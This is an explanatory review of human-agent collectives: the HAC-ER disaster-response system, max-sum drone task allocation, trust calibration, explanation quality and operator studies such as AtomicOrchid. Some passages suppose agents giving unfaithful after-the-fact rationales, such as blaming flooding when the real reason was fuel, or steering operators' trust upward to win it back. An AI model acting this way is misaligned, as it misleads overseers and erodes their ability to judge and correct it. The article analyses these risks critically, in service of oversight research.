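# Human-agent collectives: mixed teams of people and autonomous agents, and how explanations affect trust in them

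## What a human-agent collective is, and what trust and explanation mean in one

A human-agent collective is a group of people and autonomous agents that work together, in which membership changes and control can pass back and forth between people and machines. An agent here is software or a robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. One example is a search operation in which firefighters and drones divide an area between them. Waze, the navigation service that combines drivers' reports with sensor data to guide its users, is a looser example. Jennings and colleagues (2014) gave Waze as an example in *Human-Agent Collectives*, which set out the idea as a research programme. They called such systems embryonic, and nobody had yet built most of what they described.

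A person who receives a plan from a software agent must decide whether to trust it enough to act on it, often in a hurry and without any way to redo the calculation. An explanation from the agent may help the person judge the plan better, or it may only make them more willing to accept it, which helps when the plan is good and does harm when it is not.

### Tools, fleets and collectives

Often a person is in charge and the agent advises. In other cases, Jennings and colleagues point out, the agent does the work and the person helps, as with a car that parks itself or software that trades on a stock market. These roles can also change partway through a job. A person may leave more to the agent in order to deal with a more urgent request, and an agent that meets something unexpected may ask for help with a task it had planned to finish alone.

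A human-agent collective brings people, machines and information together for a task and then disbands. Nobody can simply tell the participants what to do, because many belong to different organisations, or to none, and have their own aims. They take part for money, for recognition, or because they care about the cause.

None of this is true of a tool, whose user decides what happens. Jennings and colleagues found the same assumption even in research on software that watches its users and adapts to them, where the user stayed in the foreground and the agent in the background. Supervising a fixed set of machines is closer to working in a collective, since the machines act by themselves for periods, but the supervisor stays in charge and knows which machines there are. Projects that collect reports from volunteers also mostly kept authority fixed, and drew on much the same volunteers throughout.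 In a collective, both authority and membership can change in an afternoon. A person may have to judge an agent that joined the team that morning, belongs to somebody else, and is doing a job a colleague was doing an hour ago.

### A disaster scenario and its four problems

Jennings and colleagues explain their programme through an imagined disaster. First responders, aid organisations, reporters and residents are in the area, and many of them want to know where help is needed most. Some have drones, and residents have put up their own sensors. Local people did the same after the Fukushima nuclear accident, where within two weeks they had built and deployed over 500 Geiger counters and were uploading the readings.

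In the morning everyone registers what they can offer and which jobs they would like, such as searching the streets near the school. A person or an agent then proposes a plan that sorts people and machines into teams. The responders can accept it, add a stop on the way, or object that it leaves out something important, and the agents replan until the parties agree. During the day, teams break up and form again as responders tire, drones run low on power, and more urgent tasks turn up.

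**Flexible autonomy** means that how much an agent decides alone changes with the situation. In the scenario, a group of drones starts with orders to photograph an area and not to interrupt anyone until they have finished. One drone then asks a person for help manoeuvring in a tight space beside a building, or finds something that seems worth an interruption. As the effort grows to hundreds of responders, the coordinators leave more of the planning to the agents, but take some of it back when they notice that the agents are misjudging how tired the crews are. A coordinator may spend part of a day "in the loop", where they must approve each decision, and part of it "on the loop", where they watch and step in when needed.

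Jennings and colleagues leave open who should have the last word at a given moment, but they argue that an agent that shares control will have to show its actions and its rationale if people are to hold it to account. Software has mostly worked out of sight and given people a result with little of the reasoning. The builders of HAC-ER, a disaster-response system of drones and human operators, later put part of the scenario into practice.

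**Forming teams** is partly a computing problem and partly a human one. The methods available in 2014 could handle tens of actors, assumed complete knowledge of what everyone could do and wanted, and mostly formed teams of software agents alone. A disaster involves hundreds of actors, perhaps thousands, with patchy communications and no central controller. Jennings and colleagues thought progress would come from letting each actor exchange messages only with the few others whose work affects its own, and from accepting approximate answers. People also tend to prefer stable teams and colleagues they trust, but in a human-agent collective they would have to switch teams on a computer's instructions.

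**Incentives** become a problem in the scenario after several days, when residents lose interest or help only in their own streets. The coordinators could pay them, reward them for signing up friends, or give extra credit for work further away. It is hard to predict whether such schemes will succeed, which Jennings and colleagues illustrate with two real contests.

In 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, put up ten red weather balloons around the country and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. The winning team, from MIT, recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours and then found every balloon in 8 hours and 52 minutes. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes the team's reward scheme, which set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder would get $2,000, the person who recruited the finder $1,000, that person's recruiter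 $500, and so on up the chain. Because each share was half the one before, the payments for a balloon could never exceed $4,000. Recruiting a friend didn't reduce what a person would earn for finding a balloon, and it earned them a share of the reward for any balloon the friend found. A finder could cheat by inventing a recruit and reporting the balloon under that name, which would bring in $3,000 instead of $2,000, but Pickard and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had managed this.

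In January 2012 some of the same people, now with Jennings, entered the MyHeartMap Challenge, a University of Pennsylvania contest to find and photograph the defibrillators in Philadelphia's buildings. Their team, HeartCrowd, promised to share the prize money if it won. The terms were $5 for reporting an unlisted device, $2 for verifying one, $2 for each new recruit and $1 whenever that recruit verified a report, according to UC San Diego's *International Crowdsourcing Experts Team Up to Help Save Lives* (2012). Jennings and colleagues write that this scheme, essentially the same as the one used in the balloon hunt, attracted very few volunteers this time. They attribute the difference to motive, since MyHeartMap appealed mostly to altruism.

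The evidence for that reading is thin. HeartCrowd offered small flat fees, while the balloon hunters could win thousands of dollars, and MyHeartMap's top prize was a quarter the size of the balloon hunt's. The balloon hunt was also a national race that ended within a day, while MyHeartMap ran for eight weeks in one city. Altruism may not have been a weak motive either. Merchant, Asch and colleagues, who ran MyHeartMap, reported in *A Crowdsourcing Innovation Challenge to Locate and Map Automated External Defibrillators* (2013) that 313 teams and individuals registered for it. Of the 203 who gave details about themselves, 71% named the cause as a reason for joining, 58% fun and 43% money (they could choose more than one).

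The Philadelphia Inquirer's *UPenn contest winners relied on shoe leather to find defibrillators* (2012) reports that the winners found the defibrillators on foot, not by crowdsourcing. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, a group that included two members of HeartCrowd, later drew a lesson about publicity from the contest in *Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020): "Social media needs mass media". The two contests are good evidence that a reward scheme may fail in a new setting, but they offer little evidence about why, because nobody varied one of these factors while holding the others constant.

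**Accountable information** matters because a plan may combine an aid agency's measurements with readings from a home-made sensor, and the two do not deserve equal confidence. Jennings and colleagues want the system to keep provenance, a record of which data, people, agents and steps produced a piece of information or a decision. People could then check where a claim came from before acting on it, or find out afterwards what went wrong. These records will have gaps because people do not log everything they do, and very detailed records are hard to read.

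### Trust and reliance

Trust in an agent is a person's belief that it is capable, predictable and committed to the team's goals, which is called integrity. This definition comes from Lewis and Marsh (2022), and Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2023) applied it to human-agent collectives. Capability is whether the agent can do the job now, which includes being in the right place and not being busy with something else. Predictability is how likely the agent is to succeed. Integrity is whether the agent serves the team's goals when they differ from its own, and whether it stays within the mission's moral and legal limits. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) defines predictability a little differently, as whether a teammate is acting in a way that fits the team's goals and its situation, which is close to integrity.

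Baber and colleagues work with a simulated maze. The team's goal is to get everyone out by the shortest route, but one agent must collect tokens, and the squares that hold tokens are traps for its teammates. A collector that went after every token while a teammate sat in a trap would be capable, and predictable to anyone who knew its habits, but the team would have reason not to trust it. The question of whether an agent's goals fit the team's hardly arises with an ordinary tool, but it does in a collective, because the members have different owners and purposes.

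People also have a mental model of an agent, which is their picture of what it can do, what it knows and what it will do next. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these models develop through training, briefings and shared experience. They can be badly wrong. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) gives the example of someone who thinks of a search robot as a loyal dog, when the robot only repeats a simple cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Members of a team formed that morning have had little time to correct such mistakes, so they rely on what they already know, which may be only their opinion of the fire service that supplied the robot.

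A person relies on an agent by following its advice or leaving a task to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A coordinator who must place hundreds of responders may rely on an agent she doubts because she has no alternative. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, which was socially easier to approach.

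Calibrated trust matches how reliable the agent is, so that people follow it when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds that the system's trustworthiness must be what causes the trust. Someone who trusts a good agent for its pleasant voice has the right amount of trust by luck, and would trust a bad agent with the same voice. Trust also has to vary with the situation. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, imagine a partly self-driving car trained mostly on highway data, which deserves more trust on highways than on city streets.

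For a single piece of advice there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

More trust tends to make people follow an agent more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose an agent advises on 100 choices, each between two options, and is right 80 times. A person follows 70 of the 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so she decides correctly 85 times, 70 by following and 15 by refusing. Now suppose the agent gives an explanation that makes all its advice more convincing, and she follows 78 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones. She trusts the agent more and follows it 97 times instead of 75, but she decides correctly only 79 times, one fewer than if she had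 followed it every time.

The example also shows why how often people agree with an agent is a poor measure. A person may have already reached the same answer without the advice. One remedy is to record the person's answer before showing the advice. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure.

Webb and Hunt argue that a team in the field should aim for enough trust for the task at hand, which they call satisficing. This can mean building trust, lowering it when a robot's abilities no longer suit the job, or arranging the work so that it depends less on trust in the robot, for example by giving a person more control. Flexible autonomy is therefore a way to manage trust as well as divide work.

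### What makes an explanation good

An explanation is what an agent tells a person about why it decided, advised or acted as it did. For example, an agent might advise a rescue coordinator to send a crew by the eastern road, and give flooding on the northern road as its reason. The explanation is faithful if the agent actually based its advice on the flooding. If it based the advice on fuel and added the flooding afterwards as a plausible reason, the explanation is unfaithful, even though the northern road is flooded.

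The explanation should also be relevant to the choice in front of her. She wants to know why the crew should go east rather than north, so a contrastive explanation, which compares the chosen option with a named alternative, will probably help her more than a list of everything the agent considered. She has to understand it, which rules out a table of cost weights. It has to reach her before the crew leaves, and preferably when she isn't on the radio. She should also be able to check it, for instance against a drone's photograph of the road, because even a faithful explanation can describe reasoning that relied on a broken sensor.

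These qualities conflict. A full printout of the calculation would be faithful but nearly useless, and any cut that makes it readable could remove the part that mattered. The evidence on how much to leave out is mixed. Sanneman and Shah cite work suggesting that explanations are easier to interpret when they contain less information, but they also cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which completeness improved people's accuracy and trust more than brevity did.

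They argue that it may not be possible to define the quality of an explanation by itself. In many settings, they say, an explanation is good only so far as it improves the person's awareness of the situation, keeps trust appropriate and workload manageable, and ultimately helps the person and agent perform better together.

Sanneman and Shah use three levels of awareness from the engineer Mica Endsley: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Explanations can support each level by covering what the agent did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in a similar case. In their example of a planetary rover, the engineer might need to know how much charge the battery holds, how much power the drive to the next site takes, and whether enough will remain for the scientific work there. The scientist on the same mission needs different facts.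 Experimenters can test whether the explanations are working by freezing a simulated mission at random moments and asking the engineer these questions about the rover's power.

How much an agent should explain, and when, depends on the person's workload. A busy person may miss an explanation or catch only part of it, and frequent messages add to the workload even if each is short. An explanation can also save effort if it spares the person a calculation. On trust, Sanneman and Shah want agents to give people information about their purpose, process and performance, including their limitations. Their example is a factory robot that tells a worker it can lift parts of up to 10 kg but cannot sense whether anyone is in its workspace. That ought to reduce the worker's trust specifically in the robot's ability to detect people. Team performance depends on the person and the agent together. If a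 change makes a medical imaging system more accurate but hides its errors from the doctor, the doctor and the system together may do worse than before.

This standard is practical, and it explains why the same explanation can be good for one person and bad for another, but it is weaker on faithfulness. A false reason that leads people to good decisions would pass a performance test, at least while conditions stay as they were in the test. In the example of the two roads, if the coordinator believes the story about flooding, she will sensibly send the next crew north once the water falls, although the agent's real reason, fuel, still applies. The explanation would have counted as a success in an experiment that ended before the water fell.

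A satisfaction rating records how clear or convincing an explanation seemed to the person who received it. That person usually can't tell whether the explanation was true, or whether they would have caught an error. Sanneman and Shah describe an experiment by Chakraborti and colleagues, who asked people whether a robot's explanations were easy to understand and whether their trust in it had grown. Those answers don't show which cell of the table a person would end up in. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that the trust people report can differ from the trust they show in their behaviour.

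The gap probably matters more now that many agents run on language models, which can write a fluent rationale for almost anything. Lou and colleagues argue, in a commentary rather than an experiment, that a coherent rationale can hide weak evidence, and that people may share an agent's view of a situation yet lose real oversight of the agent. Conversely, an agent that reports having no recent image of the northern road may get a poor rating and still prevent a bad decision. Sanneman and Shah therefore recommend using a trust questionnaire only alongside a measure of what people do, and testing what they know separately.

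## Drones that share out tasks and operators who can change the plan

HAC-ER (Human-Agent Collectives for Emergency Response) turned much of Jennings and colleagues' disaster scenario into working software. Ramchurn, Simpson and colleagues (2015) introduced the prototype in *HAC-ER*, and Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2016) described it in full in *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives*. The researchers designed it with Rescue Global, a disaster-response charity, and Hampshire Fire and Rescue, and tried it with over 100 users during a five-year project.

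The system follows a common division of command in the emergency services, in which Silver commanders at headquarters allocate people and equipment and Bronze responders work on the ground. Software combines reports from the public into a map of likely emergencies and picks out places for drones to check. Operators mark what the drones' cameras show, such as casualties or collapsed buildings. A planning agent uses these marks to propose tasks to rescue teams, whose members may reject them. A provenance tracker records information and decisions at every stage. Because the drones check reports before rescuers act on them, a poor drone plan can leave a false report unchecked or miss a real casualty.

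Two Silver operators run the drones, one watching the video feeds and the other making the plan. A Bronze operator can fly any drone directly from a tablet, and may ground one if the weather worsens, even if this overrides Silver's plan. The Silver planner can set a drone's route point by point, mark a region for two drones to divide and scan, or list the tasks and let the drones allocate them among themselves. Flexible autonomy here means that the planner can combine all of these methods in one mission.

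### How the drones divide the tasks

The drones use max-sum, an existing algorithm that looks for a good plan without comparing every possible one. There are six ways to assign three tasks to three drones, one each, but more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten tasks to ten drones. Max-sum avoids most of these comparisons by passing short lists of numbers between each drone and the tasks it might do.

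The software begins with a graph that links each drone to every task it could take. HAC-ER leaves out links to tasks that are too far away or don't suit the drone's sensors. Each task has a utility function, a scoring rule based on the drone's travel time, how well its equipment suits the job, and the task's priority.

Here is an invented example with three drones and three tasks. The numbers are the value of sending each drone to each task.

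| | Task X | Task Y | Task Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drone A** | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| **Drone B** | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| **Drone C** | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Each task needs only one drone. If two turn up, the task counts the better score and the other drone adds nothing.

Max-sum starts with messages from tasks to drones. For each choice the drone could make, a message gives the best value the task could reach if the other drones chose well. The message from X to A gives 9 if A comes to X and 6 if A goes elsewhere, because B would then be the best drone available. Whatever A does, the message from Y gives 8, since B could cover Y, and the message from Z gives 7, since C could cover Z.

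Drones also send messages to tasks. For its message to Y, drone A adds up the values it has received from all the *other* tasks. The total is 16 if A goes to X (9 from X and 7 from Z) and 13 if it goes to Y or Z (6 and 7). A then subtracts a constant, here 14, so that the three numbers sum to zero, and sends 2, −1 and −1. The next calculation for Y can then include the fact that A is worth 3 more at X.

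In symbols, where *x* is a possible choice for drone *i*, and U(j) is the utility of task *j*:

- Task to drone: r(j→i, x) = max [ U(j) + Σ q(k→j) ]. The sum covers the other drones *k* linked to task *j*, and the maximum is over everything those drones could choose.
- Drone to task: q(i→j, x) = α + Σ r(k→i, x). The sum covers every task *k* linked to drone *i* except *j*, and α is the constant that makes the numbers add up to zero.

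The messages go back and forth for several rounds. Each drone then adds up everything it has received for each choice and picks the one with the highest total. In the example, one round is enough. A gets 9 + 8 + 7 = 24 for X and 6 + 8 + 7 = 21 for either of the others, so it picks X. In the same way, B picks Y (24 against 23) and C picks Z (24 against 22). The plan is worth 9 + 8 + 7 = 24, and none of the six possible plans is worth more.

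These totals are exact if the graph has no loops; otherwise, max-sum gives an approximate answer that is usually good. It can handle large teams because its heaviest calculation grows exponentially only with the number of drones linked to one task. Ramchurn and colleagues chose a decentralised method partly because drones may lose contact with their base. In HAC-ER, however, the drones' computers were too weak to work out the messages from the tasks, which are the harder half of the calculation, so the base station did this.

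### What it costs to overrule the plan

An operator may have good reasons to want a different plan. Max-sum might send a drone west across the map to a task when she would rather send one from the south to film the streets on the way. The scoring rule does not include the value of that footage. She may also think one task is more urgent than another with the same priority level.

In HAC-ER, the operator clicks on a drone and then on a task. The software deletes that drone's links to every other task and runs the messages again, so the remaining drones re-plan around her choice. Suppose she sends A to Y. A's links to X and Z disappear, and Y is now guaranteed a score of at least 7. B would add only 1 at Y, raising the score to 8, but it would add 2 at X, where C would score only 4. B therefore goes to X and C stays at Z. The new plan is worth 7 + 6 + 7 = 20, the best possible once A has to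 go to Y. If a drone drops out, the software removes it from the graph and the others re-plan in the same way.

The difference between the two totals can serve as a contrastive explanation. If the operator asks why A is going to X and not to Y, an agent could answer that her alternative would lower the total by 4 points. A's score would fall from 9 to 7, B's would also fall by 2 because it would have to leave Y for X, and C would keep its task. That answer is faithful because it uses the same scores that produced the plan. It also lets her weigh the loss against what she knows, and if the film from the southern route is worth more than 4 points to her, she should overrule the plan. She would need to know what a point stands for, though, and would probably understand minutes of delay better.

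The agent would have to work out both plans and subtract one plan's total from the other's. A's own totals differed by only 3 (24 against 21) after the first round, and more rounds will not necessarily correct that gap on a graph with loops.

HAC-ER's screen drew max-sum's routes in black and the operator's in orange, next to the expected completion times, so she could try a change and compare the times before launching anything. It did not explain the plan in sentences. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a method that answers "why this value and not that one?" for problems of this type. The method adds up the costs that the choice affects under both the plan and the alternative, then lists where the difference comes from.

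However, their method keeps the other agents' choices fixed. In the drone example, A would join B at Y, nobody would visit X, and the plan would be worth 15. The explanation would show the operator's idea reducing the plan's value by 9, more than twice the real figure. She could get the right answer by asking about A and B together, but she would have to work out B's new task herself. Re-planning the other agents' tasks can never do worse than leaving them unchanged, so this kind of explanation never makes an alternative look better than it is, and often makes it look worse. An operator who relied on it would overrule the plan too rarely.

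The operator's alternative is sometimes better than the original plan. Rachmut and colleagues tested their method on simulated meeting schedules that nobody could improve by moving a single meeting. For questions that proposed the best alternative times for three or more of the ten meetings, the alternative beat the schedule 14% to 22% of the time. They count an explanation as valid only if it shows that the original choice is at least as good, so the method finds none in those cases. That result would be the most useful one for a drone operator, and the agent ought to show it to her plainly.

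The researchers also recruited 130 people and asked them which explanations they preferred. Of those who compared an explanation that cited two people's preferences with one that cited four, 81% found the shorter one easier to understand. The study did not test whether either version helped anyone notice a bad schedule.

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing that. The researchers gave 22 people plans for a simulated rescue by a dump truck, two fire engines and an ambulance. In four of the six scenarios, they planted five errors in the data behind the plan, such as a wrong speed or a missing stretcher. Participants could ask why a robot was not doing a particular task, and the system worked out a new schedule and routes for their alternative. Half the participants then saw a table of the time differences, while the other half saw an explanation that also set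 out what each robot could do and what the task required.

People with the fuller explanations corrected 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% for those with the table. But they were no better at judging whether their final plan was correct, and were right 18.2% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the other group. At least one error remained in 75% of the scenarios in the first group and in all of them in the second, so a participant who always answered "something is still wrong" would have done far better. The explanations helped people find particular mistakes, probably because the wrong numbers were visible, but didn't help them tell how many were left.

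### Workshops and a lab study

HAC-ER's planning screen came out of a series of early workshops, where the system's builders learned that emergency responders wanted to be able to question a plan. The builders described a disaster, gave the responders a set of drones, and asked them to explain their planning as they went. Afterwards the responders said what had got in their way. Ramchurn and colleagues report that the main challenge was to make max-sum's plans "understandable and adjustable". The responders also wanted to select drones with a simple click or drag, and to mark out regions for drones to patrol in case a fire or a radioactive cloud spread.

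In 2015, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues compared max-sum with purely manual allocation in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*. They recruited 40 people from university departments, 26 of them computer science undergraduates. The participants worked in pairs, with one person on the cameras and one on the plan. Each pair had six simulated drones, rough hints about where to look, and up to ten minutes to find 20 hidden targets.

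Every pair did two runs with max-sum and two manual runs without it. One run of each kind had drop-outs, in which three drones failed one by one at unexpected moments. Half the pairs did the manual runs first, and the other half started with max-sum. The researchers explained roughly how max-sum worked and warned participants that its plans might differ from their own. They did this because earlier research suggested that people who don't know an algorithm's limits will accept most of its suggestions, even wrong ones.

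| Average per run | Manual | With max-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Allocations by hand, no drop-outs | 27.4 | 5.7 |
| Allocations by hand, with drop-outs | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Tasks completed, with drop-outs | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Planner's workload rating, no drop-outs | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Planner's workload rating, with drop-outs | 31.0 | 29.9 |

The purpose of the mission was to find targets, and max-sum made no significant difference to the number found. It did save operators effort when drones dropped out, reducing mouse clicks by 32 on average. Operators with max-sum also completed more tasks in those runs, but the results varied so much between pairs that the difference was significant only for tasks that sent a drone to a single point. The 2016 account of HAC-ER concludes that the interface let operators "outperform" manual allocation, a stronger claim than these figures support.

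When nothing went wrong, planners rated the mission as more demanding with max-sum than without it, even though they did far less by hand. The interviews suggest that this was because they still had to check its plans. One participant described watching each new allocation "from the corner of my eye, just to make sure". Checking was worth the effort mainly when planners would otherwise have had to rebuild the plan by hand in a hurry, and even then the workload ratings were only about one point lower with max-sum.

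Participants had worked out by watching max-sum that it looked for short routes, didn't take their priorities into account, and would send drones over areas already searched. Some sent two drones to an important area so that if one failed, max-sum would pass its task to the other. Participants were less sure what the drones themselves could do. One person on the cameras wanted the screen to flash when a drone identified a target, but these drones could not identify targets.

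Planners sometimes disagreed with how max-sum rearranged the other drones after a change, and moved those by hand as well. A comparison like the one with the 4 points might have saved them some of these manual changes, or persuaded them to accept rearrangements they were right to reject. The study can't show which would have happened, because neither version of the screen displayed reasons.

Neither the 2016 account nor the lab study shows how often people followed max-sum when it was wrong. The 2016 account mentions that some operators relied on it too much, but gives no number. The lab study recorded how many allocations people made by hand, but not whether max-sum's suggestions were good. Five allocations by hand in a run could therefore mean careful supervision or far too little of it. Pairs also spent less time planning together before launch when they had max-sum, which may have been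 a sensible way to save time or an early sign of overreliance.

### Operator trials in 2025 and 2026

The 2015 study is now dated, and its participants were mostly students working with simulated drones. More recent trials have separately examined several factors that it combined, although most still rely on simulation.

In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people used a single helper robot to steer a swarm, a large group of robots that coordinate by simple local rules. They did better when they gave the helper task-level commands than when they drove it directly, and their performance when driving directly dropped more when the swarm was unstable. Participants still asked for a way to override the commands and drive the helper themselves, much as HAC-ER's Bronze operators could.

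Losing drones affects the operator as well as the plan. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to rate the second clip as at least as demanding as they would have if the number had not fallen. When the number rose slightly, they tended to do the opposite. Both effects disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, which the researchers attributed to a kind of mental reset.

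Losing one or two drones may therefore reduce an operator's workload less than a designer would expect, just when she has a new plan to check. This is a reason to keep the explanation after a drop-out very short, perhaps only saying which drones have changed task and why. However, the effects were modest, and Hunt and colleagues' participants only had to watch, not make or repair a plan.

People also differ in how quickly they gain and lose trust. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated swarm searching for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the swarm out to search faster or draw it in to detect survivors more reliably, and they reported each rise or fall in their trust as they went. The researchers fitted a model to each person's reports and sorted the models into three groups. About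 59% of people gained and lost trust at similar rates, 33% lost it quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% (about four people) did the reverse.

One bad re-plan early in a mission could thus make a third of operators lose trust in an agent for some time, even if it performed well afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest that an agent could estimate its supervisor's trust and guide it towards an appropriate level. But their model predicts how much a person trusts the swarm without assessing how much trust is warranted. An agent that used the model only to win back lost trust would encourage overreliance whenever the person had been right to lose that trust.

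Some trials now test what operators know, which the 2015 study did not. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), 31 people used a tablet to guide a simulated swarm past hazards and answered 28 questions about the situation during pauses. Sanneman and Shah suggest this method for testing explanations. *FleetScape* (2026) used it with experienced drone pilots, who supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones in mixed reality. An operator of HAC-ER's drones might be asked, for example, which drone will take over if another fails.

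Language models are changing how operators give orders. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) presents a system that turns one sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire, into a mission for up to five drones. The system reports incidents together with the camera frames that support them, so the operator can check the evidence. Its developers have not yet tried it with operators. Operators may also find it harder to tell which parts of the plan came from them and which from the agent when they type a sentence than when they click on a drone.

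*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists questions that anyone who buys or runs such a system should be able to answer. They include whether operators can always see, contest and override a task assignment, what the swarm will keep doing if it loses its link to them, and what the system is not designed to detect. The person waiting for HAC-ER's screen to flash would have needed to know the answer to the last question.

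## A planning agent that gives rescue teams their tasks

HAC-ER's builders needed a different kind of planner for rescue teams because firefighters can refuse a task, whereas drones go wherever the software or its operators send them. A firefighter may be too tired, may not want to leave a partner, or may find the road blocked. The builders tested the planner in AtomicOrchid, a game in which people ran around a university campus.

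In the story of the game, a satellite carrying radioactive fuel has crashed and a cloud of radiation is spreading. Players have 30 minutes to carry targets to a safe zone before the cloud covers the area, which is 400 metres square. The cloud and the targets exist only in software, but players have to reach the targets on foot. Each player is a medic, firefighter, soldier or transporter, and each kind of target needs two players with a specific pair of roles, such as a medic and a firefighter for a casualty, so players have to keep changing partners. Radiation lowers players' health, and they are "dead" when it reaches zero. Only headquarters can see the whole cloud, while a player's phone shows just the radiation level at their location.

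In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2016) explain that they used a game, AtomicOrchid, because researchers had mostly tested such planners on simulated responders, who understand every message and always do as they are told. AtomicOrchid instead involved real people, who ran, screamed and misread their phones while playing.

### How the planner chooses tasks

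The planner treats the rescue as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions when chance affects the results. The version for several people has four parts:

- The state describes the whole situation at one moment. It includes the radiation in every square of the map, each player's position, health and current task, and where each target is and whether anyone has picked it up.
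- A joint action gives every player something to do. A player can stay put, move to one of the eight neighbouring squares, or deal with a target in their own square.
- The transitions are the probabilities of each possible next state. The wind may change, and a player may not reach the square the planner chose.
- The rewards score what happens. The team gains points when it delivers a target to a safe zone, loses points if a player's health reaches zero, and pays a small cost for each action.

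The planner looks for a policy, a rule that picks a joint action for every state. The value of a state *s* under the best policy is

V(s) = max [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the maximum is over all joint actions *a*. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that *s′* comes next, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Because the value of the next state is part of the sum, the planner may send someone on a longer walk now if that leaves the team better placed for the next target.

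Nobody could solve this equation exactly for a real game, because eight players and 17 targets on a grid of 50 by 55 squares give more than 2 × 10⁴⁰⁰ possible states. The planner therefore looks ahead only from the current situation, and it assigns teams to tasks before it plans routes. For each team that could do each task, it simulates the job and what the players might do afterwards several times, and averages the scores. It then picks the set of teams with the highest total score, without putting any player in two teams or sending two teams to the same target. Finally, it finds each player a route that limits their exposure to radiation.

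In a computer simulation where responders never refused a task, those who followed the planner completed 71% of the tasks and all survived. With a version of the planner that ignored future tasks, they completed 65% and only a quarter survived. When responders instead went for the nearest task they could do, they completed 41% and all died.

### Instructions without reasons

In the first games with the planner, the agent sent its instructions straight to the players' phones. Headquarters was on the loop, but it could step in only by sending text messages that everyone received. Each instruction named a partner, a target number and a rough direction, without giving a reason. Players could accept or refuse it. The agent made a new plan for everyone whenever a player refused an instruction or a team delivered a target.

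Two teams of eight players rescued 12 and 11 of 16 targets with the agent's help. A third team rescued eight without it. The players' average health at the end was 91 and 72 out of 100 in the games with the agent and 40 in the game without it, where one player died. The comparison is weak because only one game was played without the agent, and the third team may just have been worse at the game.

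The messages from that game still show that players ignored human instructions too. Headquarters sent 43 messages assigning tasks, but the players discussed only 15 of them, and only two led to a rescue. Ramchurn and colleagues blame confusion over free-text messages and think the agent's short, fixed format was easier to follow.

Jiang, Fischer and colleagues filmed the two teams that had the agent and worked out which of its 51 instructions the teams followed (*Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams*, 2014).

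| What the instruction asked players to do | Instructions | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Take a new task with the same partner | 23 | 21 (91%) |
| Change partners after finishing a task | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Drop an unfinished task | 18 | 4 (22%) |

Players also tended to refuse tasks when the suggested partner was far away, and they followed only one of 17 such instructions. The suggested partner was 12 metres away on average when players accepted a task and 86 metres away when they refused. Most instructions to drop a task also meant finding a new partner, so the figures can't show whether players were put off by dropping the task or by finding a new partner.

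They also can't show whether the players were right to refuse. Abandoning a target 20 metres away to meet a stranger on the other side of a lake may be a bad idea, or it may be the only way to get the right pair of roles to a target before the cloud reaches it. Nobody calculated how each refusal affected the outcome, so we can't tell which refusals were underreliance and which were appropriate.

The videos show more clearly how the lack of reasons affected the teams. Some instructions needed only a short discussion. One pair had just delivered a target when the agent sent them to number 22, and one of them objected that they had already done it. His partner checked her screen and pointed to where 22 was, and they went.

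A player called LT had more trouble. She was standing with three others when headquarters suggested she go to target 10. Seconds later, the agent told her to go to 16 with a player who wasn't in the group. When another player proposed going to 10 together, she answered, "Mine is 16." Headquarters then advised against 10, and the agent changed her target to 15, with another partner who wasn't with her. LT walked back and forth beside the group and did not set off until that partner sent a message asking where she was. By the time they met, two minutes later, the agent had given the partner another task.

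Players also read reasons into instructions that came with none. AW and HB were on their way to target 44 when headquarters warned that nobody could reach it, so they stopped. The agent then sent AW to 44 again, this time with KD. AW told KD about the warning, but added, "I got it again, so, let's try." He seems to have treated the repeated instruction as a reply to headquarters. He had no way to tell whether the agent had a better estimate of where the cloud was going or had no information about the warning.

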